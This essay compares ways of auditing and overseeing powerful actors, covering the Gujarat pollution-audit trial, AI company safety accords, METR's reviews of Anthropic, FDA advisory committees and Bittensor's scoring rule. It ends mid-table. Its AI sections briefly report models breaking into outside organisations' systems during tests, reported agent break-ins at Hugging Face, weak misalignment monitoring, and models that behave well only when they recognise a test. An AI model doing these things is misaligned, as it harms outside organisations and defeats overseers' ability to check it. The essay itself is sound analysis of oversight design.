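Unannounced repeat checks were one part of an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Four economists ran it with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. They changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who rechecked their work, and compared the results with those of similar plants that kept the old system. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. In every audit market the economists knew of, whatever the industry, the audited party hired its own auditor. AI companies are now setting up the same kind of market for their own audits.

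### How Gujarat's plants bought their audits

Since 1996 the High Court of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays a private firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and water, and send a report to the plant and the regulator. The court foresaw this conflict of interest and added safeguards. An audit team may take on at most 15 plants a year, and a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator can revoke a dishonest auditor's certificate and close a plant that submits no audit.

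These safeguards did not stop plants from shopping for a lenient auditor. Under the old system, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about 200 dollars at the time. At that price many auditors cannot have taken all the samples. A firm that did the work and charged for it would have lost customers to one that made up the numbers. The regulator distrusted the reports and gave them little more than a formal review.

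To find out how false the reports were, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the measurements. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. A reading slightly under the limit makes a plant look legal without making it look suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limits.

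### The new arrangement and its results

The sample consisted of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to the new system. Each of these plants had to accept a randomly chosen auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from the colleges then rechecked a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

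Rechecking a fifth of the readings may seem too little to deter anyone, but the risk accumulates. If an auditor invents 10 readings, and each has an independent 0.2 probability of a recheck, the probability that all of them escape is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

The auditor therefore has about an 89 percent chance of having at least one invented reading rechecked. With only three invented readings the chance is 49 percent, so rechecking at this rate puts frequent cheats at much greater risk than occasional ones. The real odds differed somewhat, because one return visit could cover several readings.

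Under the new system, the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as compliant fell from 29 percent to 6 percent. Some firms, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, worked under both systems at once. They reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that chose and paid them, so honest firms volunteering for the trial cannot explain the improvement.

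Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings normally vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which rarely punished small violations, so plants slightly over a limit had little to fear from an accurate report and little reason to clean up. When its own inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10 percent of the time, compared with more than 70 percent for readings more than ten times the limit.

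### Limits of the trial

The researchers tested the changes as a single package because the sample was too small to test each one separately. The trial therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, rechecks or the accuracy bonus. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depends on the others. If nobody checked the work, an auditor could take a higher fee without doing a better audit. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the rechecks. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, the fee would not cover the cost of sampling. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus itself had an effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

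Some false reporting also continued. At treated plants, 39 percent of the auditors' soot and dust readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers'. Each year, roughly 30 percent of the treated plants submitted no audit, about the same as before the trial. The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. The trial lasted only two years, which may have been too short for auditors to start colluding with the engineers who checked them.

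The new system cost an estimated 1,300 dollars per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control. The researchers put the benefits at 7,300 dollars per plant but call these figures far from definitive.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX-owned xAI signed a two-page White House accord on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI of every kind. The accord has four layers (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. An internal team checks that these controls work. An external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board receives reports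 from everyone involved and makes sure the problems get fixed.

The accord set no deadlines, but in December the administration's AI task force agreed on some with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the audit deadline by signing a contract.

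All these promises are voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a means of enforcing it. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and the published terms do not provide for anyone to recheck the auditor's work. Reports go to the company's own directors. As Mascellino describes them, the terms do not require the company to publish the reports or send them to the government, or expressly allow the board committee to halt a release, a power that OpenAI's committee has.

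The old system in Gujarat was stricter. A regulator certified the auditors, limited how long an audit firm could keep a client, received every report and could close a plant, yet auditors still falsified more than a quarter of the readings. AI auditors may behave better, since AI companies are few and famous, and an auditor who missed a disaster at one of them would be ruined. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in such concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that in recent US history this was not enough to keep reporting reliable without a regulator.

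People who sell audits have made a similar complaint. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues for rules that would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the prices in Gujarat suggest that the complaint is justified.

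The internal teams, like Boeing's delegates, will work for the company they check. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that the company ignored them. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had asked for faster testing. Under the accord, an internal team with the same concerns could report them to the board committee. This is an improvement, partly because directors who have received a written warning cannot easily claim ignorance later.

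The accord has the advantage of speed. Congress has not agreed on a law and Trump opposes one, whereas the six companies agreed to start within months. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start", and its text says governments may eventually turn the measures into law. Trump also said he was considering a board of ten people to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board could assign auditors to companies, but he did not say who would sit on it or what powers it would have.

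### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union divides the work inside a company in more detail. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, tells developers of the most capable models how they can comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter on safety and security asks a company to allocate four responsibilities:

- Risk owners are executives who run activities such as research or product development. They manage the risks their models create and respond to serious incidents.
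- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and may not also run research or products.
- Overseers supervise the whole process from a committee of the board or another independent body.
- Assurance providers, usually internal auditors and sometimes outside ones, tell the overseers whether the process is adequate.

The rule about the monitoring executive does separate duties, because a chief risk officer who delays a launch may be doing the job well, whereas a head of product who misses the launch date has failed at part of the job. Making managers responsible for the risks also prevents them from treating safety as somebody else's concern. But one company still appoints and pays all these people, and its chief executive may be able to replace most of them.

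Under the Code, companies should also have independent outside evaluators test their models. A company may skip this step if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched and found nobody qualified. The company chooses the evaluators, as it does under the White House accord.

The company must send its safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Under the AI Act, the Commission can recheck what the company reports by demanding documents, running its own evaluation or appointing independent experts to run one. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but the duties in the Act apply to companies whether or not they sign.

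The Commission's powers resemble those of the regulator in Gujarat, whose threats worked only on plants that expected it to carry them out. AI companies will likewise respond to a power to recheck only if they expect the Commission to use it, so the effect of the EU system will depend on how often the AI Office runs its own evaluations.

### METR's review of Anthropic

An outside review of an AI company's evidence already exists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) defends the company's judgment that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. In the section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, Anthropic claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm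 from several kinds of misalignment. The published version has redactions.

Three researchers at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work relatively lightweight because they relied on that document alone. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but they attributed it mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

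The most telling disagreement concerned examples that Anthropic had included in the internal report but left out of the public version. These led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much and could not have discovered the mistake. A company may have good reasons to withhold such examples, since they might show an attacker or a future model how to evade the monitors. The public then needs someone it trusts to read them and report how much they matter.

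Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after its comments but kept all their conclusions. This counts in Anthropic's favour, but when companies can veto reviews, the public can learn less from the ones that are published. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, four of them critical, and the companies block three of the critical ones. The public sees seven reviews, only one of them critical, and concludes that evaluators are rarely worried.

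METR obtained better terms for its next assessment. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether the missing material mattered to the findings. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. It also thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR could question how Anthropic had applied its own threshold because it had access to more than the public report.

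METR is a nonprofit that solicits donations. It has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to their models. It therefore depends less on the companies it evaluates than an ordinary auditor does, but Anthropic still decides whether to invite it back, what to show it and what to do about its criticisms. Aswad (2026) questions in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether oversight on these terms can be meaningful.

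| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who rechecks | Who receives the report | What can follow a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Nobody routinely | The plant and the regulator | Fines, closure or loss of utilities |
| Gujarat, trial | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineers from independent colleges | The plant and the regulator | Fines, closure or loss of utilities |
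| White House accord | The company | The company | Nobody specified | A committee of the company's board | The company should fix the problem |
| EU Code and AI Act | The company | The company | The Commission, if it chooses | The company's overseers; model reports go to the AI Office | Orders, fines or withdrawal of the model |
| METR's October review | Anthropic | Mainly donors, by METR's past account | Nobody | The public, unless Anthropic objects | Anthropic decides |

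### Meta's Oversight Board

METR has no guaranteed income from the companies it reviews, and a company that pays its reviewer can usually stop paying. Meta, then called Facebook, tried to solve this problem in 2019 when it created the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who review its decisions about what people may post. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the Board and added $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the Board's code of conduct, but not for how the member voted.

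Meta set the Board's remit. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations do not, and most decisions about how Meta's products work are outside its authority. When Meta ended fact-checking in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the Board could not prevent it. Three months later, the Board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily. Secure funding protected the members' freedom to criticise Meta but did not widen the range of decisions they could reverse.

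Several members now recommend that AI companies learn from the Board. Nossel's *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) draws on her experience as a member to assess what effective AI oversight would require. The title refers to Ulysses, who had his crew bind him to the mast before he could hear the Sirens. An irrevocable trust similarly binds a company, which gives up the money before it knows which rulings it will oppose. Yoshino and Lemos's *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026) makes a related case. Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, summarise that case as a call for independent and representative overseers who apply standards from outside the company. Nossel, Yoshino and Lemos are defending an institution they belong to, as is Aswad, one of the Board's co-chairs.

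External standards would address the weakness in Meta's design only if they also specified which decisions the overseers may review. An AI company could fund a board generously and let it rule on individual chatbot answers, but keep every decision about releasing models to itself. The Board also usually rules after a post has gone up or come down, and Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, whereas an AI company cannot recall copies of a dangerous model that people have already downloaded.

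### Whether only insiders can do the work

Trump raised a common objection to outside audits on the day of the signing. He told reporters that AI models are so complex that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into" them. The fuller objection is that a company's staff know how they trained a model, can read its records and notice when a result looks odd, while outsiders would need months to learn as much, and each one admitted adds to the risk that the company's secrets leak.

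AI companies have already given an outside evaluator access. In October 2025, Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other materials with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. If four competitors can admit the same evaluator voluntarily, a law could require them to do so. They could still reduce the risk of leaks by keeping the most sensitive material on their own premises.

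A more serious constraint is that few groups have the skill to assess a leading model, and choosing among them is already a political matter. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a charitable movement in which worry about AI is common. A government that picked the auditors could reject competent ones over such ties, or favour those who shared its views. Drawing auditors by lot would keep both the company and the government from choosing, but it achieves little when there are only three or four candidates. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor must first learn a client's business. A fixed term of several years would suit AI companies, provided the company could not end it early.

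Anthropic overlooked an incident in its own records despite its inside knowledge. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January, which staff discovered in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's own staff found the gap because they had to hand over the records to someone else. Outsiders bring risks too, since all four break-ins happened during tests that an outside partner had built.

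In the Gujarat trial, ordinary private firms still did the audits, and engineers with suitable equipment repeated a fifth of the measurements. An AI company's own testers could likewise continue to run most of the tests, while an evaluator they did not choose picked some to repeat without notice. This would work well for a count of completed hacking tasks, which a second team can reproduce, but less well for misalignment, because no instrument measures a model's aims as a probe measures soot. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, both teams will record the same reassuring result.

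## Expert committees overruled and replaced: Aduhelm and the US vaccine committee

Even when an audit is honest, the decision rests with someone who may disagree with it. US health agencies have worked this way for decades. Before deciding whether a new medicine may be sold, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote. The vote is advisory, and an FDA official may decide against it.

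The committees check the evidence without working for the agency or the drug's maker. The law requires their meetings to be public, so anyone can compare the vote with the later decision. The FDA still has much influence over the result because it chooses whether to call a meeting, words the question and appoints the voters. From 2017 to 2021, about half of those voters were temporary members, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. Their recommendations matched the FDA's later actions slightly more often than permanent members' recommendations did, but the difference could be due to chance.

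### The Aduhelm trials and the vote

Aduhelm is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers believe amyloid starts the disease, though removing it may not help once the damage is under way. The drug's maker, Biogen, ran two almost identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 1,640 patients in each. In March 2019 it stopped both early because an interim analysis predicted they would fail.

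Six months later Biogen announced that the prediction had been wrong about EMERGE. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* (Heidebrink and Paulson, 2024) gives the results. Doctors rated patients from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe impairment) in each of six areas, such as memory and personal care. In EMERGE, the total rose over 18 months by 1.74 points in patients on a placebo and by 1.35 in those on the high dose. Decline was 22 percent slower on the high dose, but the difference of 0.39 points is less than half a point, the smallest change the scale can register in one patient. ENGAGE found no benefit. Across the two trials, brain scans showed swelling or small bleeds in 41 percent of patients on the drug and 10 percent of those on the placebo, mostly without symptoms.

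On 6 November 2020 the FDA asked its committee on nervous system drugs whether the EMERGE trial could serve as the main evidence that Aduhelm worked. None of the 11 members said yes. *Conventional Versus New Treatment* reports ten votes against and one abstention.

The FDA approved the drug anyway on 7 June 2021, but for a different reason. It had spent nine months considering ordinary approval, which would have required convincing evidence that patients did better. On 7 April 2021 a council of the FDA's own experts also reacted unfavourably to ordinary approval. Three weeks later the agency told Biogen that it would consider accelerated approval instead. Under this procedure, a drug for a serious disease can go on sale if it improves a substitute measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The substitute here was the amount of plaque in the brain, which nobody had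 asked the committee about.

### The FDA's reasons

A month later, three of the officials responsible defended the decision in *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease* (Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni, 2021). They agreed with the committee that the clinical results were not convincing on their own. But they argued that Aduhelm had plainly reduced plaque in every trial that measured it, and that across several antibodies, patients who lost more plaque tended to decline more slowly. Earlier antibodies that failed had removed little or no plaque. Patients and their families had told the agency that they would accept some uncertainty in return for earlier treatment, and a patient who waited for another trial would not recover the abilities lost in the meantime. The officials also argued that Congress had written the accelerated approval law for cases like this, and that the law requires only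 a reasonable likelihood of benefit.

On this account, the FDA did not contradict its committee. It accepted the committee's answer and then considered a different question, with a lower threshold that Congress had set. That argument is reasonable, and the choice of threshold was not the committee's to make. But whether a reduction in plaque predicts a benefit to patients is a scientific question, and the committee's members were well placed to answer it. They had just examined ENGAGE, in which plaque fell and patients did no better. The FDA could have held another meeting without delaying the drug by much, and it was willing to give Biogen until August 2029 to complete the follow-up trial to confirm the benefit.

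Later evidence on plaque is mixed. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that a related drug, lecanemab, had slowed decline by 27 percent in a large trial. The FDA approved lecanemab in January 2023 based on plaque reduction. According to Alzheimer Europe's *FDA grants traditional approval for lecanemab for treatment of early Alzheimer's disease* (2023), an FDA committee unanimously endorsed the drug's effectiveness before it received full approval that July. But Heidebrink and Paulson point out that another antibody, gantenerumab, removed a similar amount of plaque and failed to help. Officials who relied on plaque in 2021 had some basis for doing so, but they expressed more confidence than the evidence justified.

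### The FDA's dealings with Biogen

The more troubling part of the case took place before the vote. In June 2019 the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data from the stopped trials together. Congressional staff spent 18 months investigating what followed and counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the two in the year from July 2019 (*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce, 2022). The true number is unknown because the FDA did not keep a clear record of its informal contacts.

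The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the committee. The FDA had previously used this format only for cancer drugs on which there was broad agreement. There was no such agreement on Aduhelm, because the agency's own statisticians had objected that the results were inconsistent. Biogen could see the FDA's position in advance and received guidance on its own sections. In October 2020, FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had written and move it into the company's part of the document. The committee was supposed to hear from both the company and the regulator checking its claims, but readers of the document could not reliably tell which of them had written a given passage.

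An internal FDA review, finished a week before the approval, found nothing inappropriate in the early contacts with Biogen, although it said the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects". It concluded that the joint document had been a mistake, given the disagreement inside the agency. When the congressional report came out, the FDA told ABC News that it had based its decision on a scientific evaluation of the data and had already begun making changes in line with the recommendations.

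These findings show that the agency had weakened the separation between producing evidence and checking it, but they are weaker evidence that Biogen controlled the agency. FDA officials went further than the company by recommending a label that covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had enrolled only people in its early stages. Some Biogen staff worried that so broad a label would damage the company's credibility. Biogen accepted it, and the FDA narrowed it a month after the approval. Officials who had worked beside the company for a year may have come to share its hopes. The committee's members, who had not worked with Biogen, voted no even after reading the joint document.

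### What happened to the drug

Three committee members resigned within weeks. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". The resignations drew attention to the case but also removed three independent voters from the committee and left the FDA to choose their replacements.

The FDA could let Biogen sell Aduhelm but could not make anyone buy it. The Cleveland Clinic, Mount Sinai and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to offer the drug. Biogen had set the price at 56,000 dollars a year and hoped for annual sales of up to 18 billion dollars, but revenue in 2021 was 3 million dollars. Biogen halved the price at the end of that year. It had expected more than 85 percent of the intended patients to be on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. In April 2022 Medicare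 limited coverage to patients in approved studies, and few others could afford the drug.

Biogen gave up Aduhelm in January 2024. It said it was redirecting its resources and denied any concern about safety or effectiveness, according to *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease*. It also ended the confirmatory trial, so that trial will not establish whether the drug has the benefit the FDA expected.

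### How often the FDA overrules its committees

This case was unusual, because the FDA is rarely more lenient than its expert committees. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which a committee voted. The agency departed from the recommendation 83 times (22 percent), and was stricter than the committee in 62 of those decisions and more lenient in 21.

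The three-to-one ratio overstates the agency's caution, because committees said yes far more often than no. The FDA was stricter than the committee after 23 percent of favourable recommendations and more lenient after 19 percent of unfavourable ones, according to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019). Almost half of the stricter decisions came in 2008 and 2009, and fewer than a tenth came in the last two years of the period, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*.

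Brennan (2019) found in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* that only eight of the lenient decisions approved a new product, about one a year. In another 12, a committee had recommended a safety measure, such as a new warning, and the FDA had not adopted it within a year. Committees had held only 27 meetings on such measures, so anyone looking for undue leniency would do better to start with drugs already on sale than with new ones.

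*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023), a second study, followed the drugs for longer. It covered 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 and checked what had become of each drug by November 2022. Kesselheim was one of the researchers, but they used public records that others can check.

| | All votes, 2008–2015, after one year | New drugs, 2010–2021, after one year | New drugs, 2010–2021, by November 2022 |
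|---|---|---|---|
| FDA stricter after a favourable vote | 62 decisions (23%) | 22 of 149 (15%) | 5 of 147 (3%) |
| FDA more lenient after an unfavourable vote | 21 decisions (19%) | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The last column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced. Over the longer period, the FDA eventually approved a third of the drugs its committees had rejected. Half of these approvals came at least 700 days after the vote, when new evidence may have existed, so the FDA did not necessarily overrule the experts each time. It approved Aduhelm after 213 days, making it one of eight new drugs approved within a year of a negative vote. The committee had been nearly unanimous against Aduhelm, whereas the committees the FDA departs from are usually divided.

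An override by itself is therefore weak evidence that industry has captured the agency, because a captured agency would not refuse dozens of products that outside experts had endorsed. The overrides don't look like contempt for evidence either, since a regulator has to weigh things that a yes-or-no vote leaves out, including the doubts of members who voted yes.

### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. Its votes carry more weight than most advice because federal law ties insurance coverage to the recommendations the CDC adopts. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members.

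Kennedy said that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that it had become a rubber stamp for new vaccines. His department added that the previous administration had filled 13 of the 17 seats in 2024, which would have kept the new one from appointing a majority until 2028. The complaint about appointments has some merit, because an outgoing government that fills most of a committee in its last year has also tried to settle future votes. The complaint about conflicts would justify removing any member with a serious one, but it does not explain why all 17 had to be removed at once.

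Two days later Kennedy named eight replacements, including prominent critics of Covid-19 vaccination policy, and later appointed others. The new committee weakened the recommendations on hepatitis B vaccine for newborns and on Covid-19 vaccines generally. On 5 January 2026 the CDC also cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal district judge, blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving, set aside the new committee's votes and blocked the CDC's January change. According to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026), Murphy reasoned that the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires such committees to be balanced, and that Kennedy had instead picked "distinctly unqualified" people for a body meant to consist of vaccine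 experts. But the Act gives little protection to the members Kennedy dismissed, because the official who appoints members of a federal advisory committee can normally dismiss them at will.

The order is a preliminary injunction, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026), so it applies only until the court decides the whole case. The government appealed in May but contested only the block on the 13 appointees, not the rulings on the votes and the childhood schedule. In June it asked for a faster appeal, and the medical groups replied that the health department had itself stalled for months, as Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal* reports.

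At a hearing on 6 October, the appeal judges expressed doubts about the order. David Barron, the chief judge, said it did not explain why the law allowed Murphy to block the appointees, and that the harm the block was meant to prevent was unclear. The plaintiffs' lawyer answered that the block protected public health. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. The committee has too few members to vote and had cancelled two meetings by the time of the hearing. The government argues that the block is preventing recommendations on flu shots and other vaccines.

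### Overruling a vote and replacing the voters

After the FDA overruled its committee, the ten votes against Aduhelm and the members' reasons remained on the public record. Hospitals, insurers and Medicare could weigh both against the agency's defence and decide for themselves. The officials had to explain their decision, and in doing so they conceded that the committee had been right about the trials.

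The committee Kennedy had appointed voted for the hepatitis B change, so he did not have to overrule anyone. A researcher who counted disagreements, as Zhang and colleagues did, would record this as officials following expert advice. Daval and colleagues mention the same difficulty with the FDA's high rate of agreement with its committees. The committees might persuade the agency, they might predict its decision, or the agency might organise them to favour the decision it wants.

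The change at ACIP was at least easy to see, because Kennedy publicly dismissed every member on one day. That gave the medical groups something to challenge. Doctors could also turn to the American Academy of Pediatrics, which publishes its own vaccine schedule. A more patient official could have replaced a few members each year with people who had respectable qualifications but whose opinions he could predict. No single appointment would have caused a scandal, and a court would have found it harder to call the resulting committee unbalanced.

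Litigation was also a slow and incomplete remedy. Murphy's order came nine months after the dismissals. It could cancel votes, but it did not reinstate the 17 members or give the country a working committee.

### Terms, removal and nomination

Members of ACIP had four-year terms, which limited how long they could stay but did not protect them from being removed early. If Kennedy could have removed members only for cause, such as misconduct or an undeclared conflict of interest, he would have had to make a case against each of the 17. Such a rule works only if someone other than the secretary judges whether the cause is real. It would also have protected members who were merely mediocre.

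If Congress had protected members' terms, it would also have had to space them evenly. With 17 seats and four-year terms, four or five seats should fall vacant each year, and a new secretary would appoint a majority of nine in a little over two years. A government that stayed in power that long could change the committee's majority, but it could not do so in a week. Because 13 seats had been filled in a single year, protected terms alone would have kept the previous administration's choices in place for most of Kennedy's time in office.

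Outside nomination would have addressed the fault that Murphy found. If Kennedy had been required to appoint from lists drawn up by scientific academies and medical societies, he could still have looked for sceptics on them, but he would have had trouble finding 13 people whom a judge would call distinctly unqualified. Nominators also have interests of their own. Medical societies represent doctors who give vaccines, and one such society led the lawsuit. Several nominating bodies with different interests would be safer than one, for the same reason that separate appointers are. Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors without an outside nominator, and OpenAI's board can replace members of its safety committee without showing cause.

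None of these rules would have changed the outcome for Aduhelm, because nobody removed or threatened the committee's members. The FDA bypassed the committee by changing the grounds for approval. If the agency had been required to consult the committee again whenever those grounds changed, it would have had to persuade the members that plaque was a good enough measure or publicly overrule them on that point. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA rarely consults a committee again before approving a drug the committee has rejected.

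The FDA also consults its committees less often now. They held 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, and an earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that the share of new drugs going before a committee fell from more than half in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021. The agency may have good reasons, including the resources needed to prepare a meeting, but an official can also avoid an unfavorable vote by not asking for one. Protecting committee members from dismissal is therefore of little use unless somebody else, or a fixed rule, can require the official to consult them.

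## Bittensor: an AI network run by stake and a small group

On Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work, a judge's vote counts in proportion to the tokens behind it, whereas each member of the FDA and vaccine committees has one vote. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded the network in 2019 to apply the mechanics of Bitcoin to AI, according to Fortune (2025). Computers on the Bitcoin network compete to process transactions and earn new coins, while those on Bittensor compete to do AI work, such as generating images or training language models, and earn a token called TAO.

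### How Bittensor pays for AI work

Bittensor consists of subnets, each a market for one kind of work. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) reports 128 subnets in March 2026, with up to 256 participants in each. A subnet's owner defines the task and how to judge the work. Participants called miners do the work, and validators test and score it. The network weights each validator's scores by its stake, meaning the tokens locked up behind it. Some of these tokens may be the validator's own, and the rest belong to holders who delegate them for a share of its earnings.

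The network regularly creates new tokens and pays them out by formula. The standard split gave 41 percent of a subnet's tokens to miners, 41 percent to validators and 18 percent to the owner. According to Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order*, an upgrade in October 2026 let owners change the split once a week, provided miners get at least 33 percent and the owner no more than 33 percent.

Validators produce the evidence about a miner's work and, by voting with their stake, also decide what the work is worth. Software then pays the miner without anyone's approval. A storage network can rely less on voting because a cryptographic proof can show that a computer still holds a file, but no such proof exists for the quality of an essay. Honest validators may rate the same essay differently or test the miner with different questions, so colluding validators can pass off their scores as ordinary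 disagreement.

### The scoring rule

Bittensor combines the scores with a rule called Yuma Consensus. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* defines the consensus score C of miner j as

C_j = the largest w for which Σ S_i × [W_ij ≥ w] ≥ κ

Here S_i is validator i's share of the stake, and W_ij is the score validator i gave miner j. The square bracket equals 1 if that score is at least w and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the share of stake held by validators who gave the miner a score of at least w. The threshold κ (kappa) is normally 0.5. The software lowers any score above C_j to C_j and leaves lower scores unchanged.

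Suppose three validators with 55, 30 and 15 percent of the stake score a miner 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9.

| Possible consensus score | Validators who scored at least that high | Stake behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | The smallest | 15% |
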